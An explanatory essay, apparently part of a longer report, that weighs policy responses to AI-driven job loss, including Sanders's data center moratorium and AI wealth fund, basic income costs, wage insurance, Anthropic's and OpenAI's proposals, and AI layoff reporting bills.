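A tax on automation would charge a company when a machine takes over a person's work. In Falk and Tsoukalas's model of the layoff trap, it was the only remedy that removed the excess automation. The usual objection is that nobody can say what counts as a robot. A mechanical arm clearly does, but a booking website also replaces clerks. Governments could avoid this problem by taxing labor less instead. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) calculate in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* that abolishing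 payroll taxes would cut the cost of employing people by roughly 15%. But those taxes pay for Social Security and Medicare, so the government would have to find the money elsewhere.

In his 2020 presidential campaign, Sanders proposed that large companies give their workers 2% of the stock each year until they held at least 20%, and that workers elect 45% of the board. The stock alone would not make up for lost jobs. If a company saves $400,000 a year by replacing a department whose workers earned $1 million, a 20% stake entitles all the company's workers together to $80,000. The board seats could matter more, because directors chosen by workers could argue for retraining a department's workers before the company closes it.

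### A halt to new data centers

Sanders has found more allies for his data center moratorium. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced it with him in March 2026 and introduced the House version on 24 June with nine cosponsors, according to her *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

Senator Bernie Sanders' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers, including projects already under way. The halt would last until Congress required federal approval of AI products before their release, adopted policies to prevent job displacement, and made sure the public shared in AI's wealth. New data centers would also have to meet conditions on electricity bills, the environment and local consent. Sanders said a moratorium "will give us time," according to VTDigger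 (2026).

Opponents of such a halt say that companies would simply build abroad. To prevent this, the bill would ban exports of chips and other AI computing hardware to any country without comparable laws. Hardly any country has such laws, so companies would struggle to build abroad with American chips. They could still rent existing foreign data centers, and China makes its own chips. The ban would keep some of the data centers from moving, but it makes the bill much more expensive because American chip makers would lose most of their foreign sales of AI hardware.

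Some workers would also lose their jobs immediately under the bill. The office of Michigan's governor, Gretchen Whitmer, says a single data center in the state will create more than 2,500 union construction jobs (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026, *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman's private one-hour meeting*). Better software could also keep making AI cheaper on the chips companies already have, so the bill would delay job losses among clerks and programmers but not prevent them.

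On 17 November, two weeks after the midterm elections, a group of House Democrats urged Congress to pass the bill, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) reports that Hawley, a Republican senator, had called for a moratorium the week before. In June, though, his condition for ending a halt was that data centers pay for their own power and water, which would do nothing for displaced workers. New York already has a state moratorium, and stricter rules are on their way to the governor, according to Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (2026).

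### Half of the largest AI companies

In June 2026 Sanders introduced a bill to take half the stock of every company with at least $200 million in yearly AI sales. The bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, says companies would have 90 days to separate their AI business from the rest. The president would nominate seven commissioners from a list provided by Congress. They would vote the public's shares and could block decisions that hurt workers.

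The public fund would pay out 5% of its value each year. Sanders put that value at $7 trillion, which gives $350 billion a year, or just over $1,000 for each American.

Munis (2026) points out in *Make AI work for ordinary people* that OpenAI and Anthropic were not profitable. Sanders replied that the public could not lose money, because "We're not buying it. We're getting it." That is true, but it doesn't explain where the money for the fund's yearly 5% payout would come from. If the companies paid no dividends, the fund would have to sell 5% of its shares every year, and the public's stake would fall from 50% to 30% in ten years.

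Losing the public's 50% stake would matter to Sanders because he wants the public to have control as well as money. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked to see him in early June, soon after Sanders announced the plan, and they talked for nearly an hour in Sanders's Senate office. Altman said that he also wanted the public to own part of the AI companies but could not support 50%. Sanders's staff said the two had not agreed on his main points, including the 50% stake that would give the public decision-making power. Sanders had also objected to the industry's spending on elections.

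A government that owns half of an industry has less reason to police it. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a regulator cannot stay neutral toward companies it partly owns (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*). Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, adds that the government would have an incentive to make sure those companies never fail. The bill forbids using the fund's money for bailouts, but Congress could use other money. The fund's commissioners would also face a conflict over jobs. They would have to look after both workers and the fund's finances, but if AI companies earn more by replacing workers, the fund earns more too.

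Other critics expect companies to move abroad, The Center Square reports. The bill would still tax a company that moved if its managers stayed in the United States or most of its shareholders remained the same. It could not tax a rival founded in another country.

The bill had no cosponsors in June. A smaller stake is more likely, since Trump has also proposed that the government take equity in AI companies.

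### Hinton and a basic income

Hinton told the BBC in May 2024 that he had advised Downing Street officials that a universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, was a good idea. But he has never thought it was enough. According to Ma, he said in the September 2025 Financial Times interview that it "won't deal with human dignity".

Suppose each of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States received $1,000 a month:

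270 million × $12,000 = $3.24 trillion a year

That is a tenth of US output. The table shows what share of AI companies' revenue it would take, and what share of their profit if profit were 30% of revenue.

| AI revenue per year | Share of revenue needed | Share of profit needed |
|---|---|---|
| $125 billion (OpenAI and Anthropic now, roughly) | 26 times all of it | 86 times all of it |
| $2 trillion (what Bain says the industry will need by 2030) | 1.6 times all of it | 5.4 times all of it |
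| $10.8 trillion | 30% | All of it |
| $21.6 trillion | 15% | Half |

AI companies therefore can't pay for a basic income on their own any time soon, and neither could Sanders's fund. To pay out $3.24 trillion at 5% a year, the fund would have to hold about $65 trillion of stock, more than nine times his estimate.

Taxes on everyone could fund the $12,000 payments, and the net cost would be smaller than the total paid out because many people would return some or all of the money in tax. If the government took an extra 10% of all income, someone who earned $40,000 would pay $4,000 and receive $12,000. Someone who earned $120,000 would break even, and people who earned more would cover the difference.

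Taxing wages is a poor way to raise money if AI is replacing workers, though. In one of the futures that Dynan and colleagues examine, AI adds twice as much to productivity growth as in another, but all the extra income goes to owners of capital. The federal debt ends up no lower than in the other future, because the government taxes capital much more lightly than labor. Funding a basic income in that future would require higher taxes on profits, capital gains or spending. The standard objection is that investors would invest less or move their money abroad.

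Dynan and colleagues also collected evidence on Hinton's point about dignity. In a survey of 12,000 Americans about a future in which robots do almost any job better than people, 67% thought life without traditional jobs would be mostly bad. Asked how people should then get an income, 39% chose a guaranteed public job and 31% a universal payment. In an experiment in a refugee camp, work improved people's wellbeing more than cash alone, and two-thirds of those with jobs were willing to keep working for a while without pay.

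But a German study found that people who had been unemployed for a long time became much more satisfied with life when they reached retirement, although they still had no work. They apparently suffered more from failing to meet others' expectations than from having nothing to do. Those expectations might change if hardly anyone worked, but that would take years. Hinton's worry is therefore well founded for the first people to lose their jobs, but weaker for later generations.

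The government could also offer jobs. In the 1930s, two federal programs each employed about 3 million people, roughly 6% of the labor force. Dynan and colleagues suggest care for children and old people as the modern equivalent, because it needs little equipment and many families can't afford it. Ten million such jobs at $50,000 each would cost $500 billion a year, less than a sixth of what the basic income would cost.

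### What Musk, Anthropic and OpenAI propose

Musk wants the government to send out checks for a "universal high income". According to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026), he argues that robots will make so many goods that the checks won't cause inflation. He has not said which taxes would pay for them.

If the high income in Musk's plan means $5,000 a month for each adult, the checks would cost $16.2 trillion a year, half of today's US output. If the government simply created the money, output would have to grow by roughly half to keep prices stable. Even then, the money would go to the robots' owners as soon as people spent it, so the government would have to tax it back or create more every month. The plan therefore needs either taxes on people like Musk or unprecedented growth.

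Anthropic (2026) arranged its June proposals by how high unemployment gets:

| Unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for everyone, wage insurance, training tied to employers |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, help for the hardest-hit industries, rules to slow displacement |
| Above all past peaks | Income support for years; perhaps a basic income, new taxes or public funds |

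Wage insurance pays displaced workers who take a lower-paid job part of the difference between their old and new wages. An older American program, for workers aged 50 and over who had lost their jobs to foreign trade, paid half the difference for up to two years, with a limit of $10,000 in total. Someone who went from $60,000 a year to $40,000 would have reached that limit after one year. Studies found the program got people back to work sooner, though Anthropic notes that results in Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

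Anthropic says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for the worst case. But in an essay the same day, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested funding a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or capital gains, according to *Senate Banking Committee holds hearing on artificial intelligence* (Huamani, 2026).

Anthropic also promised $200 million for research on how to protect workers. That is less than a day's revenue at its October rate, but a lot of money for social science. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) says most grants will be between $5 million and $30 million, so the fund could pay for between 7 and 40 projects. The ideas include trials of guaranteed jobs and of paying people enough to live on for years, which could test Hinton's claim about dignity. Anthropic, which sells AI, will choose the projects, but universities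 and other outside institutions will carry them out.

In its April paper, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund, partly paid for by AI companies, and benefits that expand automatically in a crisis (The Next Web, 2026). It also recommended higher taxes on capital and "exploring new approaches such as taxes related to automated labor" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Altman called the paper a starting point. Suggesting that politicians explore a tax commits OpenAI to very little, and Sanders got no firmer promise from Altman in June.

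### Making employers report what AI does to jobs

Two bipartisan bills would improve the data on how AI affects jobs. Hawley and Mark Warner, the senator who warned about graduate unemployment, introduced one in November 2025. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report layoffs caused by AI to the Labor Department every quarter. A month later the Republican Jim Banks introduced the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which the Democrat John Hickenlooper now also backs. According to Roll Call, the act would add questions about AI to federal surveys and make employers disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff. Banks and Hickenlooper were still asking for support at a hearing in July 2026.

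Employers can give misleading answers, and a layoff report misses the beginners a company never hired. At the hearing, Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center proposed a better approach, which is to have employers add each worker's occupation to the wage reports they already send the government. Statisticians could then see which jobs were shrinking without asking anyone why.

### Testing the proposals against three futures

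Nobody knows how many jobs AI will replace, so a proposal is more valuable if it helps in very different futures.

| Proposal | Little job loss | Heavy but temporary loss | Permanent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better reporting | Calms false alarms | Shows who needs help | Shows that the jobs are not coming back |
| Automatic unemployment benefits | Cost almost nothing extra | Support people until they find work | Help at first, then need a successor |
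| Wage insurance and training | Help a few people | Help many | Do little without jobs to move to |
| 32-hour week | Raises costs | Spreads the work, but is hard to undo | Spreads the work that remains |
| Tax on automation | Discourages useful machines | Slows layoffs | Slows layoffs and raises money |
| Worker ownership | Raises some incomes | Pays little when profits fall | Pays only people who still have an employer |
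| Data center moratorium | Costs jobs and growth | Gives workers time | Postpones the loss |
| Public stake in AI companies | Pays a little | Pays too little | Pays more as AI earns more |
| Basic income | Costs far more than the problem | Goes mostly to people with jobs | Becomes necessary in some form |
| Musk's high income | Far too expensive | Far too expensive | Possible if output grows enormously |

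Better reporting and automatic unemployment benefits are worth having in all three futures. Reporting costs little, and every other decision depends on it. The benefits cost much less than a basic income because they go only to people without work. If unemployment reached 10%, about 17 million people would need support. Paying each of them $25,000 a year would cost $425 billion, about an eighth as much as the basic income.

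Employers and economists often object that long-lasting unemployment benefits discourage people from looking for work, but research that Anthropic cites found little of this effect in the last two deep downturns, when jobs were scarce. A more urgent, practical problem is that many states run their benefits on old computer systems that were overwhelmed during the pandemic, and repairing them in the middle of a crisis would be too late.

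Anthropic's plan relies mainly on the unemployment rate to trigger its stronger measures, which is a weakness. If displaced workers stopped looking for work or took much worse jobs, the rate could stay near today's 4.0% and those measures would never start. Anthropic recognizes this and wants governments to watch wages and labor force participation too, but it sets no thresholds for them.

Some measures meant for a temporary crisis could do harm in a permanent one. Anthropic warns that tying support to employment would be a mistake if most people could no longer find work. Tax credits for companies that keep their staff are one example of such support. In the worst future that Dynan and colleagues consider, unemployment rises by two percentage points over 30 years and another 4% of adults leave the labor force, which is much milder than what Hinton fears.

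A modest public stake in AI companies is also worth having in all three futures, for a different reason. It would pay little if AI disappoints and a great deal if AI takes over most work, which is when people would need the money. Owning half of the stock would probably be too much, because the government would then depend on the companies it has to regulate. A 10% stake, the share the government already took in the chip maker Intel, would be much easier to defend. At Sanders's valuations it would pay each American only about $200 a year, which is too little to help much if someone loses a job in 2027, so its main use would be as insurance against the future Hinton predicts.
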